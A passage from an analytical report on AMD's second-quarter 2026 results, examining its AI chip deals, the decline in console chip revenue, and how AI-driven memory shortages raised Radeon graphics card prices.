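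AMD responds that the warrants give both companies a reason to make the project succeed. Hu said the Meta contract's structure "tightly aligns AMD and Meta around execution and long-term value creation". She expected both contracts to increase AMD's adjusted earnings per share, so in her view they are worth the cost of the shares.

It helps AMD's case that OpenAI and Meta have to take the first gigawatt before they earn any shares, because they must find the money for it elsewhere. Meta can draw on its large advertising profits. OpenAI relies much more on outside investors, and it could use shares from early tranches to help pay for later ones. AMD and OpenAI have agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes. That seems a fair description in general, since OpenAI gets a volume discount in the form of shares whose value depends on AMD's success.

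Anthropic's agreement looks more circular, because the investment is cash and AMD has not said that the purchases must come first. In its quarterly filing, AMD reported new investment commitments of up to $5 billion through 2028, subject to certain conditions. It did not name the recipient, but the amount and timing match the Anthropic agreement. If Anthropic bought all 2 gigawatts, for at least $20 billion, AMD's money could cover at most a quarter of the cost, or up to half if Anthropic bought only one gigawatt.

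AMD also supports customers in less publicized ways, such as guaranteeing rent. By June 27 it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data center rent for commercial partners, on leases of up to 15 years, and would have to pay if a partner defaulted. It has also agreed to buy computing capacity from cloud companies, which it expects to use itself or pass on to others. These arrangements could have supported some of the second quarter's sales, but AMD does not name the partners or say how many of its chips they bought.

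The warrants and the Anthropic investment could not have paid for the MI350 GPU sales behind the quarter's growth. No warrant shares had vested, and AMD announced its agreement with Anthropic on July 22, almost four weeks after the quarter ended. The concern about circular demand is stronger for MI450 sales, especially if OpenAI or Anthropic has trouble raising money from other investors.

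## Console chips, the main cause of the gaming decline

AMD named console chips as the main reason gaming revenue fell 31%. Sony and Microsoft were buying fewer chips for the PlayStation 5 and current Xbox consoles, which had been on sale since November 2020. AMD still supplies the processors for both, so it had not lost the business to a competitor.

### From design contract to sale

The engineering fees that console makers pay reduce AMD's risk. With a Radeon processor, AMD pays for development itself and then has to find buyers. But the fees don't guarantee that a console chip will sell. In its annual report, AMD warns that its semi-custom revenue depends on the success of its customers' products, and that AMD has no control over how those customers market them.

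AMD books revenue from console chips while they are in production, based on the costs it has incurred plus an estimated margin. It does this because the customer cannot cancel its order and has to pay for work already done, and AMD could not sell the chips to anyone else. Suppose a customer orders one million chips at $100 each, and each chip costs AMD $80. If AMD has incurred half of the $80 million total cost by the end of June, it books that $40 million plus a $10 million margin. Second-quarter revenue then includes $50 million from the order, even if AMD has not delivered any chips.

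AMD books Radeon revenue when it ships the processors, and it has to allow for returns and price cuts on stock that distributors have not sold. Console makers cannot return their chips. If consoles go unsold, Sony or Microsoft bears the cost at first, and AMD's revenue falls later, when the next chip order is smaller.

AMD's console chip sales swing more than console sales do because console makers' stocks also change. A console maker needs roughly as many chips as the number of consoles it sells, plus any increase in its stocks or minus any decrease. Suppose a company sells 20 million consoles in a year and adds 4 million to its stock of chips and finished consoles, so it needs 24 million chips. The next year it sells 19 million consoles and uses up the extra stock, so it needs only 15 million chips. Console sales have fallen by 5% and AMD's sales by 38%. In the third year the company sells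 18 million consoles and keeps its stock steady, so AMD's sales rise by 20% while console sales fall again.

### The console cycle

Console makers sell the same basic hardware for years, which gives game studios a fixed design to write for. Sales usually grow at first as more games come out, then decline once most interested players own the console and others are waiting for its successor. The PlayStation 5 came out seven years after the PlayStation 4. If the current generation lasts as long, it was about four-fifths over by the spring of 2026.

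Lin Tao, Sony's chief financial officer, said in TechRadar's *Sony says Ghost of Yotei made a significant contribution* that PlayStation 5 unit sales had "decreased moderately in the latter half of the console cycle". Sony sold 16 million of the consoles in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, down from 18.5 million the year before, according to Thurrott's *Sony Sold 1.5 Million PS5s in Quarter, Down 46 Percent*.

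AMD's console chip revenue has changed more abruptly. Custom products and development services, the closest published measure of console chip sales, made up 25% of company revenue in 2023 (about $5.7 billion), 8% in 2024 (about $2.1 billion) and 9% in 2025 (about $3.1 billion). AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) reports that revenue from the whole Gaming business rose from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2025, and attributes the increase to both console chips and Radeon.

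AMD's custom-chip revenue fell by more than 60% in 2024, when the consoles were only about four years old. Sony still sold 9.5 million PlayStation 5s in the last three months of that year, the console's best quarter ever, according to Thurrott's *Sony Sold 9.5 Million PlayStation 5s in Console’s Best-Ever Quarter*. AMD's custom-chip revenue then rose by about half in 2025, even though PlayStation 5 sales from April to December were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

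Changes in console inventories most likely explain both movements. In August 2025, Su told analysts that console inventories had returned to normal (AMD, 2025), which suggests that console makers had spent part of 2024 using up chips and consoles they already had. The drop in custom revenue in 2024 averaged about $900 million a quarter, far more than the $343 million decline in gaming revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Lower console orders can therefore cause a decline of that size even without expensive memory.

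### Why the second quarter of 2025 was so strong

Gaming revenue rose 73% that quarter, partly because stocks had returned to normal. Su also said that customers had begun preparing for the holiday season and demand for AMD's new series of Radeon processors exceeded supply.

The table compares AMD's gaming revenue with Sony's console sales. The revenue for late 2024 is calculated from the 50% growth that AMD reported a year later, and the revenue for the third quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

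| Quarter | AMD gaming revenue ($ million) | PlayStation 5 sales (million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| October–December 2024 | about 560 | 9.5 |
| January–March 2025 | 647 | 2.8 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,122 | 2.5 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,298 | 3.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 843 | 8.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 720 | 1.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 779 | about 1.6 |

AMD earned 62% of its 2025 gaming revenue between April and September, while Sony sold nearly half of that year's PlayStation 5s between October and December. AMD's sales peak earlier because console makers need the chips to build the consoles. Its gaming revenue then fell by 35% in the last quarter of 2025, even though that was the PlayStation 5's best sales quarter of the year. Quartz's *AMD's Gaming Revenues Set to Decelerate* attributes the fall to lower semi-custom sales.

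The 31% decline is therefore the difference between a weak quarter and one in which customers with normal stocks were building up for the holidays. Gaming revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 20% below the 2025 quarterly average of $978 million. That is still a substantial fall, and the average includes the slow winter months, so the comparison quarter explains only part of the drop.

Console chips lifted gaming revenue 8% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but the same seasonal pattern makes that gain less encouraging. Gaming revenue rose by $59 million between those quarters, compared with $475 million between the same quarters of 2025. Part of the 2025 gain came from the new Radeon series, but preparations for the 2026 holidays still seem to have started slowly. In August, AMD forecast that gaming revenue would fall again in the third quarter.

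### How many consoles Sony sold

Microsoft does not publish Xbox unit sales, so the best evidence on console demand comes from Sony. Sony reports the number of consoles shipped, some of which may still have been in shops at the end of each quarter.

PlayStation 5 sales held up until the autumn of 2025. Sony sold 3.9 million consoles from July to September, slightly more than the 3.8 million it sold a year earlier, according to GamesMarket's *Sony reports strong figures from the PlayStation segment* (2025). The decline began in the holiday quarter, when sales fell by about 16% year on year to 8 million. Thurrott's *Sony Earnings Rise Slightly but PlayStation 5 Sales Fall 4.1 Percent* reports that Sony called that season "challenging". In the first three months of 2026, sales fell by 46% year on year to 1.5 million.

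For the quarter matching AMD's second quarter, Sony (2026) reported lower hardware revenue because it had sold fewer units. The number of units is less certain. Thurrott's *PlayStation 5 Sales Hit 95.3 Million Units* (2026) gives 1.3 million for the quarter, but the running total rose by about 1.6 million, from 93.7 million in March to 95.3 million in June. Using the running totals, sales fell about 36% from 2.5 million a year earlier. AMD's custom revenue fell by about half over the same period. The two figures cover different products, but changes in inventory would produce a larger swing in chips than in consoles.

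The drop in console sales hurt AMD much more than it hurt Sony. Operating profit in Sony's gaming segment rose 37% that quarter, and PlayStation's monthly users reached a record for June. Sony earns money whenever those users buy games or subscriptions, while AMD earns nothing more from a console after selling the chip.

### What age explains and what price may explain

Consoles have traditionally become cheaper as they age, but this generation became more expensive. Sony had raised the PlayStation 5's price several times by November 2025, according to Engadget's *Sony has sold 84.2 million PlayStation 5s since launch* (2025). US tariffs probably contributed, since Sony had predicted they would cost it ¥100 billion (about $700 million) that fiscal year. Sony raised the price again in April 2026 because of the shortage of components, chiefly memory.

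Comparing the PlayStation 5 with the PlayStation 4 at the same age roughly separates the two influences. If age alone caused the decline, PlayStation 5 sales should have slowed about as much as PlayStation 4 sales did. The table takes its totals and gaps for September 2025 from GamesMarket and those for March 2026 from VGChartz's *PS5 Ships 93.7 Million Units as of March 2026* (2026). The December totals are the March totals minus sales in the January–March quarter.

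| Date for the PlayStation 5 | PlayStation 5 total (million) | PlayStation 4 total at the same age (million) | Gap (million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | 84.2 | about 86.3 | about 2.1 |
| December 2025 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 2.2 |
| March 2026 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 3.3 |

The gap hardly changed over the 2025 holidays. The PlayStation 5 sold 8 million units, compared with about 8.1 million for the PlayStation 4 in the equivalent quarter. The PlayStation 5's 16% drop from the previous holiday season was therefore normal for its age, even after several price increases.

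In the next quarter, early in 2026, the PlayStation 5 sold only 1.5 million units, down from 2.8 million a year earlier. The PlayStation 4 sold 2.6 million at the same age. If the PlayStation 5 had matched that, its sales would have fallen by 0.2 million instead of 1.3 million. By this measure, the console's age explains only a small part of the fall.

Price increases don't explain the rest well. The April increase came after the quarter had ended, and the earlier increases had not stopped the console from keeping pace over the holidays. Sony may have shipped fewer consoles because shops still had stock left from a disappointing season. Some players may also have been waiting for Grand Theft Auto VI, which its publisher had delayed from May to November 2026. A shortage of parts seems less likely. Sony had said in February that it had secured the memory it needed through the end of 2026, although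 it could have lowered its sales plans because memory was expensive.

The evidence that high prices reduced sales is stronger over the longer term. Outlook Respawn, citing the market research firm Circana, reports that the average price of a new console in the United States rose from $235 in November 2019 to $439 in November 2025, while sales fell from 3.9 million units to 1.6 million. Both months fall late in a console cycle, as the PlayStation 4 was six years old in the first and the PlayStation 5 was five in the second. The average price also depends on which consoles people bought, and some of the increase is inflation. But the 87% rise is much larger than inflation, and it very likely put off many buyers.

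AMD's own forecast suggests that the consoles' age was the main cause of its second-quarter gaming decline. In February 2026, two months before Sony's April price increase, Su predicted that semi-custom revenue would fall by a "significant double digit percentage" that year. GamesBeat's *AMD reports $10.3B in Q4 revenues, up 34% as AI drives sales* (2026) quotes her attributing the expected decline to the consoles entering their seventh year. In May she said that first-quarter semi-custom revenue had fallen "as expected at this stage of the console cycle". PC Gamer's *'We now expect second half gaming revenue to decline more than 20%'* (2026) quotes Hu's forecast that higher memory and component costs would affect gaming demand in the second half of the year, after the second-quarter decline.

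Besides the age of the consoles, higher console prices probably also contributed to AMD's second-quarter gaming decline. AMD makes chips in the spring for consoles that players buy months later, so a console maker that expects high prices to hurt its holiday sales will order fewer chips in advance. Memory costs had already risen by February, and Su may have allowed for them in her forecast even though she mentioned only the console cycle. Most likely, the aging consoles and a strong comparison quarter would have caused a large decline anyway, and higher prices made it somewhat worse. AMD does not publish enough detail to measure the effect of price.

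### When new consoles could raise revenue

A new generation of consoles would end the decline caused by the current consoles' age. Microsoft has made the firmest commitment to AMD. In 2025 the two companies announced a multiyear agreement under which AMD will design custom chips for the next Xbox devices, including consoles, PCs and handhelds. Su said in February 2026 that work on the next Xbox chip was progressing well enough "to support a launch in 2027". AMD therefore expects to be ready by then, but Microsoft could still choose a later date.

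Sony's plans are less definite. It is working with AMD on Project Amethyst, an engineering program that applies machine learning to games, but the announcement did not include a chip order for a PlayStation 6. According to Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 93.7 million* (2026), Sony forecast roughly flat operating profit, excluding one-time items, for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 because it expects to spend more on its next platform. AMD also has a smaller new customer in Valve, whose Steam Machine was due to start shipping in early 2026.

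Engineering fees will not fill the gap before the new consoles arrive. At the end of 2025, AMD had $315 million of revenue yet to earn under contracts with an original term of more than a year. Fees for the next consoles can only be part of that amount, which covers the whole company and includes products and licenses as well as design work. The full $315 million is less than a tenth of AMD's 2025 gaming revenue.

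AMD would record the larger gain when it starts making the chips, before the consoles reach shops. If the next Xbox goes on sale in time for the 2027 holidays and orders follow the 2025 pattern, AMD's revenue from it would start to rise in the second or third quarter of 2027. How much it rises would depend on how many consoles Microsoft expects to sell, and expensive memory could still reduce that number by raising the launch price.

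## How the memory shortage raised the price of graphics cards

The memory shortage that made consoles more expensive also raised the price of Radeon graphics cards. Su said the higher prices reduced demand for the cards in the second quarter of 2026. The shortage began with purchases of memory for data centers.

### Why memory makers favored data centers

Computers hold the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). PCs and servers mostly use a type called DDR5, graphics cards use GDDR, and AI accelerators use HBM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They can move much of their factory capacity from one type to another, so companies that buy memory for graphics cards compete with cloud companies for the same wafers.

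Cloud companies have far more money to spend. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that the largest ones would nearly double their capital spending in 2026 and spend 47% of it on memory and flash storage. Part of that share reflects higher prices rather than larger quantities, but it also shows how much these companies were willing to pay.

Making a gigabyte of HBM reduces the supply of other memory by more than a gigabyte, because HBM needs more wafer area per bit. Each die in an HBM stack needs room for thousands of vertical connections through the silicon and for a much wider data path, so it is larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one fault can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, about 78% of the stacks work (0.98¹²).

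Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation used in AMD's MI350 series, takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. When a manufacturer moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM3E, it therefore loses about three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM3E it gains.

Demand for ordinary DDR5 also contributed to the shortage. According to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 purchases in May 2025, when buyers still had the advantage, and early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. The market shifted in suppliers' favor in the third quarter of 2025, when cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and stocked up on DDR5 for their servers.

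By then server DDR5 was becoming as attractive to make as HBM. Zafar, in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, reports TrendForce's estimate that some types of DDR5 earned more per wafer. Later prices make this plausible. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for an average of $60.33, or $3.77 per gigabit, on November 27, 2026, according to 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the next generation of HBM. At these prices, if a wafer yields three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM4, the DDR5 wafer would bring in at least twice as much money. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the DDR5 figure is a spot price, which applies to one-off purchases, and large customers usually pay less.

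AI agents increase demand for server DDR5. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) identifies general-purpose servers with x86 processors, such as EPYC, as the main memory platform for agents. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that cloud companies ordered more memory as CPUs became easier to get. Every additional EPYC processor AMD shipped therefore added a little to the memory shortage that was hurting Radeon.

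### How far contract prices rose

Large buyers get most of their DRAM at contract prices, which they usually negotiate with the makers each quarter. TrendForce raised its forecasts for these prices as the market rose. It first expected conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, to rise by 8% to 13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In October it raised the forecast to 18% to 23% (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025), and by late November it expected 45% to 50% (SemiMedia, *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply*, 2025).

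TrendForce first forecast that memory prices would rise another 55% to 60% in the first quarter of 2026. StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* attributes the expected increase to US cloud companies that had locked in capacity and left other buyers to accept higher prices. EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* reports that TrendForce then raised its forecast to 90% to 95% and expected PC memory prices to at least double within the quarter.

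| Quarter | Change in contract price from the previous quarter | Type of figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45% to 50% | Forecast from November 2025 |
| Q1 2026 | +90% to 95% | Revised forecast |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | Press reports cited by TrendForce |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to 18% | Forecast from July 2026 |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to 15% | Forecast from autumn 2026 |

These increases multiply. From the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026:

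- Low end: 1.45 × 1.90 × 1.80 = 4.96
- High end: 1.50 × 1.95 × 1.80 = 5.27

Conventional DRAM therefore cost about five times as much in AMD's second quarter as it had nine months earlier. By the end of 2026 it would cost six to seven times that earlier price.

The second-quarter figure is the least reliable in the table. It comes from *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article also gives increases of about 40% for the third quarter and 20% for the fourth, both well above TrendForce's own forecasts. Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If the average price had risen by 40%, shipments would have had to fall by 11%, which seems unlikely while the makers were expanding production. TrendForce's forecast of 13% to 18% implies that shipments grew by 6% to 10%. This calculation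 is rough because the revenue includes HBM, but it favors TrendForce's forecast and suggests that the 80% for the second quarter may also be too high. If the true second-quarter increase was half that, DRAM cost about four times as much as it had nine months earlier.

Memory prices rose more slowly in the second half of 2026, partly because PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could pay. Long-term agreements also capped the price of nearly half of all purchases in the fourth quarter. But these caps mainly protect the customers who signed the agreements, many of which are cloud companies.

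### When new factories could help

Memory makers need years to build and equip a factory. In November 2025, Samsung said it planned to start a new production line in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028. A month later, Micron said its first new factory in Idaho would begin producing wafers in mid-2027. Some capacity arrived sooner, and in July 2026 TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described new factories from all three makers as coming online.

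The makers don't expect this to end the shortage soon. In October 2026 Samsung predicted that memory would remain scarce through 2028. SK hynix said that contracts signed or under negotiation covered nearly all of its DRAM and HBM output through 2029. Both companies benefit when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with some caution.

TrendForce expects smaller increases in 2027: 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Together, these would raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year. If this forecast is right, anyone waiting for cheaper memory before buying a graphics card would have to wait until at least 2028.

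Han (2026) reports a gloomier estimate in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That can hardly be true of total output, since TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing. It could be true for buyers without long-term agreements, who get what is left after the cloud companies take their share.

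### Graphics memory became expensive despite weak demand

AMD's current Radeon RX 9000 cards use GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, while Nvidia's newer cards mostly use GDDR7. TrendForce found in July 2026 that weaker notebook sales had reduced demand for both types, and that an Nvidia workstation card had used less GDDR7 than expected. Memory prices rose anyway because memory makers had moved capacity to other products.

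Demand for graphics memory fell while its price rose, which points to a cut in supply and is good evidence that the data center boom was responsible. If gamers had driven up the price by buying more cards, demand would have risen too.

*記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), which summarizes TrendForce's research, reports that by October suppliers were steadily reducing GDDR6 production and withdrawing from the market. At the same time, some PC brands were considering GDDR6 again to lower their costs. AMD's cards depend on GDDR6, and switching to GDDR7 would not have been easy because it needs the advanced production capacity that makers preferred to use for server memory.

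### From AMD's kits to the price in a shop

AMD sells board manufacturers such as Sapphire, ASUS and XFX a kit that contains the graphics processor and its memory. TweakTown's *AMD plans to increase the price of its graphics cards by 10-15%* (2026) explains that AMD buys the memory itself, so higher memory prices directly raise the price of the kit.

AMD's cards had only just come down to their launch prices when the increases began. Wccftech's *AMD To Raise GPU Prices By At Least 10%* reported in November 2025, citing the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, that AMD had told its partners to expect an increase of at least 10%. An anonymous source in distribution put the increase at $10 for every 8 gigabytes of memory in Tom's Hardware's *AMD raises Radeon RX 9000 GPU prices*, with another due in January 2026. Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the graphics card trade, put the first increase of 2026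 at $20 for cards with 8 gigabytes and $40 for cards with 16, according to Wccftech.

These figures are enough for a worked example. Suppose that AMD originally paid $3 per gigabyte for GDDR6, that both increases went ahead, and that they exactly covered the higher cost of memory. Suppose also that the card maker adds 10% to its costs, the distributor 5% and the shop 10%. For a card with 16 gigabytes:

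1. The memory originally costs 16 × $3 = $48.
2. The two reported increases add $20 + $40 = $60, so the memory now costs $108.
3. The card maker passes on the $60 with its margin, as $66.
4. The distributor passes on $69.30.
5. The shop raises the price of the card by about $76.

The starting price and the margins are assumptions, but the $60 comes from the reports. AMD launched the 16-gigabyte RX 9060 XT at $349 and the RX 9070 XT, which has the same amount of memory, at $599. An extra $76 raises the price of the RX 9060 XT by 22% and the RX 9070 XT by 13%. More expensive memory therefore raises the prices of cheaper cards by a larger percentage, and their buyers probably have the least money to spare.

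Board Channels expected the price of 16-gigabyte cards to rise by about 600 yuan during 2026, which TweakTown's *AMD will reportedly increase the price of 8GB Radeon GPUs by $20* converts to up to $85 by the end of the year. With the margins in the example, the $40 increase alone adds only $51, so the forum was probably allowing for further increases in the kit price.

If GDDR6 had followed the rest of the DRAM market, though, the same 16 gigabytes would have risen from $48 to about $240 by the second quarter, adding around $244 to the shop price. The reported increases were much smaller. GDDR6 prices may have risen less than those of other memory, or AMD may have been using older stock and contracts. AMD may also have accepted a lower margin. *AMD或在11月再次涨价 提高GPU+GDDR6显存供货价格* (吕, 2026) reports that AMD had raised Radeon prices several times in 2026 but still had not covered its higher costs.

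Nvidia's partners may have had a harder time. Wccftech also reported that Nvidia had stopped supplying memory with its GPUs, which would leave card makers to buy it from memory companies at high prices. Later reports mention price increases on Nvidia's own kits, so Nvidia seems to have kept supplying memory to at least some partners.

### The increases reported since July

AMD reportedly raised its kit prices again in the summer. TrendForce's *AMD Reportedly Raises GPU-GDDR Kit Prices by ~10% for AIB Partners* (2026) dated the increase to July, while TweakTown's *AMD Radeon GPU prices set to increase by 10% in August* (2026) reported an increase of at least 10% from August, after AMD had waited to see whether Nvidia would raise prices first. Both reports trace back to Board Channels and most likely describe a single increase that AMD postponed by a month.

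Memory was not the only reason prices rose. 吕 attributes the August increase to TSMC, which manufactures most of AMD's chips and had told its customers it would charge more. Demand for AI chips may also have contributed to TSMC's increase, which is a separate cost from memory.

In September, TechRadar's *AMD may be planning a 'price adjustment' of its GPUs and CPUs* reported industry talk of another price increase of about 10%. *Drágulhatnak az AMD videókártyák novembertől* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, dated the next increase to October 1 and reported that AMD would raise prices again in November.

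The November report spread quickly at the end of October, which made it look better supported than it was:

- InternetUA's *AMD готує нове підвищення цін на Radeon через подорожчання пам’яті* (2026) took it from VideoCardz, which had taken it from Board Channels.
- Funk (2026), in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month*, brought it to American readers a day later.
- IT之家's *消息称 AMD 拟计划本月再调涨 GPU + D6 显存套料供货成本* (2026) attributes it to ChannelGate, an account that belongs to Board Channels.

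The articles appeared in several languages, but all drew on a report from Board Channels. It said that AMD now reviews its kit prices every quarter, that GDDR6 had become 8% to 10% more expensive in the third quarter, and that AMD had already raised prices once in October. It added that a second increase, probably a sizable one, could follow in November.

The November increase is an industry rumor that AMD has not confirmed, and its size is unknown. InternetUA treats the October increase as a claim too. A company that reviews its prices quarterly would not normally raise them twice in five weeks, though perhaps the October increase covered only part of the higher cost. Adding 10% to the $108 in the worked example comes to only $11, so the cost of memory alone can't explain a large second increase. Board Channels has a good record on card prices, according to TweakTown, so the report may well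 be right.

The YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed tracked shop prices in ten countries, and InternetUA reports that the average graphics card became about 35% more expensive in the three months to the end of October. In October alone, the 16-gigabyte RX 9060 XT rose by 17%, and the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT by 12%. All three cards have 16 gigabytes of memory, but the RX 9060 XT is the cheapest, so a similar increase in dollars would raise its price by a larger percentage.

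But the quarter's memory costs explain only part of the increases. On a $349 card, that extra $11 for memory adds about $14 to the shop price, or 4%. Some of the rest may come from earlier cost increases that reached buyers only after shops had sold their older, cheaper stock. The 35% average also includes Nvidia cards, many of which were in very short supply, so shops and card makers could charge more than their costs required.

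### How much did prices hurt Radeon sales?

Discussing the fall in gaming graphics revenue from a year earlier, Su said costlier components had raised card prices and "weighed on overall demand." Hu said Radeon shipments also fell from the previous quarter, but AMD gave no figure for either decline.

When revenue falls and prices rise, the number of cards sold falls by a larger percentage than revenue. In a hypothetical case where AMD's average kit price was 15% higher than a year earlier and its Radeon revenue was 10% lower, it would have sold 78% as many kits (0.90 ÷ 1.15), a drop of 22%.

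The tracked shop prices can't directly confirm Su's statement, because they cover August to October and she was describing April to June. The best evidence for her quarter is the $60 of kit price increases reported earlier. Cards had been selling near their launch prices in November 2025, so an increase of 10% to 25% by the following spring is plausible. The later shop prices show that higher costs reached buyers, so there is little reason to doubt her account of prices.

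Her account of demand is probably right as well, though other things also reduced Radeon sales. In the second quarter of 2025 AMD had just launched a new series and could not make enough of it, so sales a year later would have had trouble matching that level even at stable prices. The fall from the first quarter of 2026 may partly reflect early buying. Several brands had told distributors and shops to stock up before the year's first price increase, and shops that did so needed fewer cards in the second quarter.

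But early buying should also have helped AMD in the second quarter. Reports were already circulating that AMD would raise prices by 10% to 15% in the second half of the year, which gave card makers a reason to order before July. Radeon shipments still fell, so card makers probably did not think ordering early was worthwhile, either because they had enough unsold stock or because they expected too few buyers.

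Gamers who found Radeon cards too expensive had few cheaper alternatives. Nvidia's prices rose too, and by late October its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, cost around €6,500, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Many people who already owned a working card could keep it for another year. When they did, AMD lost the whole sale, not just the revenue it would have lost if they had bought a cheaper Radeon.

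## Whether AI growth caused the fall in gaming

AI demand raised memory prices, and according to Su, the higher prices reduced AMD's Radeon sales. AI growth therefore almost certainly caused part of the fall in gaming revenue, but people disagree about how large a part.

### The two readings

The headline of TechSpot's *AMD's data center business just more than doubled* (2026) ends with "and gaming is paying the price", which suggests that the AI boom that doubled AMD's Data Center revenue also shrank its gaming revenue. On this account, cloud companies outbid the makers of consumer hardware for memory, consoles and graphics cards became more expensive, and fewer people bought them. AMD may also have had a reason to neglect gaming, because it can earn more from a wafer or an engineer in the data center business.

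TechSpot applies the price explanation to consoles and the Steam Deck handheld as well as to graphics cards, but Su applied it only to graphics cards. HotHardware (2026) is closer to Su's statement, calling the data center "partially responsible" for expensive cards.

AMD attributes the fall in gaming revenue mainly to the age of the consoles. Su's February forecast and the larger drop in custom-chip revenue in 2024 both support this. Gaming revenue also rose by half in 2025, when the AI boom was well under way, which suggests that AI growth does not reliably hurt gaming.

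AMD has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, since it sells to both gamers and the companies that are making gamers' hardware expensive. But Su brought up component costs herself when discussing Radeon, so she wasn't hiding the connection.

Data center revenue can also rise while gaming revenue falls without either affecting the other. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports second-quarter revenue up $11.5 billion, 50% Y-Y*, writes that data center growth "offsets" stagnation in gaming. That is true of AMD's total revenue whatever caused the stagnation.

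### What "primarily" implies

AMD said the $343 million fall in gaming revenue was "primarily" due to console chips. If that means more than half, console chip revenue fell by at least $172 million, and gaming revenue would have fallen by at least 15% even if Radeon graphics revenue had stayed flat.

The limit applies to the decline in Radeon revenue, but expensive memory may have reduced revenue by more than that. For example, if Radeon revenue fell from $400 million to $350 million but would have risen to $420 million with cheap memory, then expensive memory cost AMD $70 million in revenue, $20 million more than the decline. Radeon revenue could well have risen with cheap memory, because it was still growing year over year in the first quarter of 2026.

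Memory costs may also have reduced console orders, in which case AI would account for more of the fall. The word "primarily" limits how much of the fall came from graphics cards, but not how much AI caused.

### PC processors faced the same memory costs and grew

PCs also need memory, but AMD's Client revenue rose 23%, which at first sight is strong evidence against the price explanation. Su reported record revenue from notebook processors, in addition to the more than 50% growth in Ryzen PRO sales.

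Most of that growth came at Intel's expense, however. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, estimates that the industry shipped 1.1% fewer PC processors than a year earlier, while AMD shipped 34% more. If AMD's shipments had also fallen 1.1%, its 6% lower average price would have left Client revenue about 7% below the previous year's. Gains in market share therefore added roughly $700 million, more than the entire increase in Client revenue.

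Other figures from the same firm support this. Olšan reports in *Tržní podíly GPU* that AMD's share of all PC graphics processors rose from 14% to 21% in a year. Most PC graphics processors are built into CPUs, so the share is a rough guide to how many PCs contain an AMD chip.

AMD had no similar way to grow in consoles. It already supplies both Sony and Microsoft, so when their consoles sell badly, it can't make up the lost sales by winning customers from a competitor.

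The nearly flat PC market is more informative than AMD's own growth. Memory cost several times what it had nine months earlier, yet processor shipments had hardly changed. But Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, says PC makers had rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter, so they probably bought more processors than they needed for the PCs they were selling. PC makers can also put less memory in cheap models when it is expensive, but Sony and Microsoft can't do this with their consoles because developers have written games for a fixed amount.

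Desktop PCs are a closer comparison for gaming, and they did much worse than notebooks. Peddie (2026) estimates in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that the industry shipped 14 million desktop processors, 33% fewer than a year earlier. TweakTown's *AMD claws back ground against Intel in the CPU market* (2026) reports a smaller decline of more than 20%, and puts AMD's share of the desktop market at 34.9%. In May, AMD had expected "solid" demand for Ryzen in the second quarter and lower PC shipments only in the second half of the year.

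The desktop slump fits the price explanation, since people who build their own PCs buy memory at shop prices, but two facts weaken that evidence. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Discrete GPU Market Share Surges To 94%* reports that the comparison quarter was unusually strong because buyers were rushing to get ahead of US tariffs. Desktop processor shipments also recovered to 17.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, when memory cost even more.

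### The industry sold more graphics cards, not fewer

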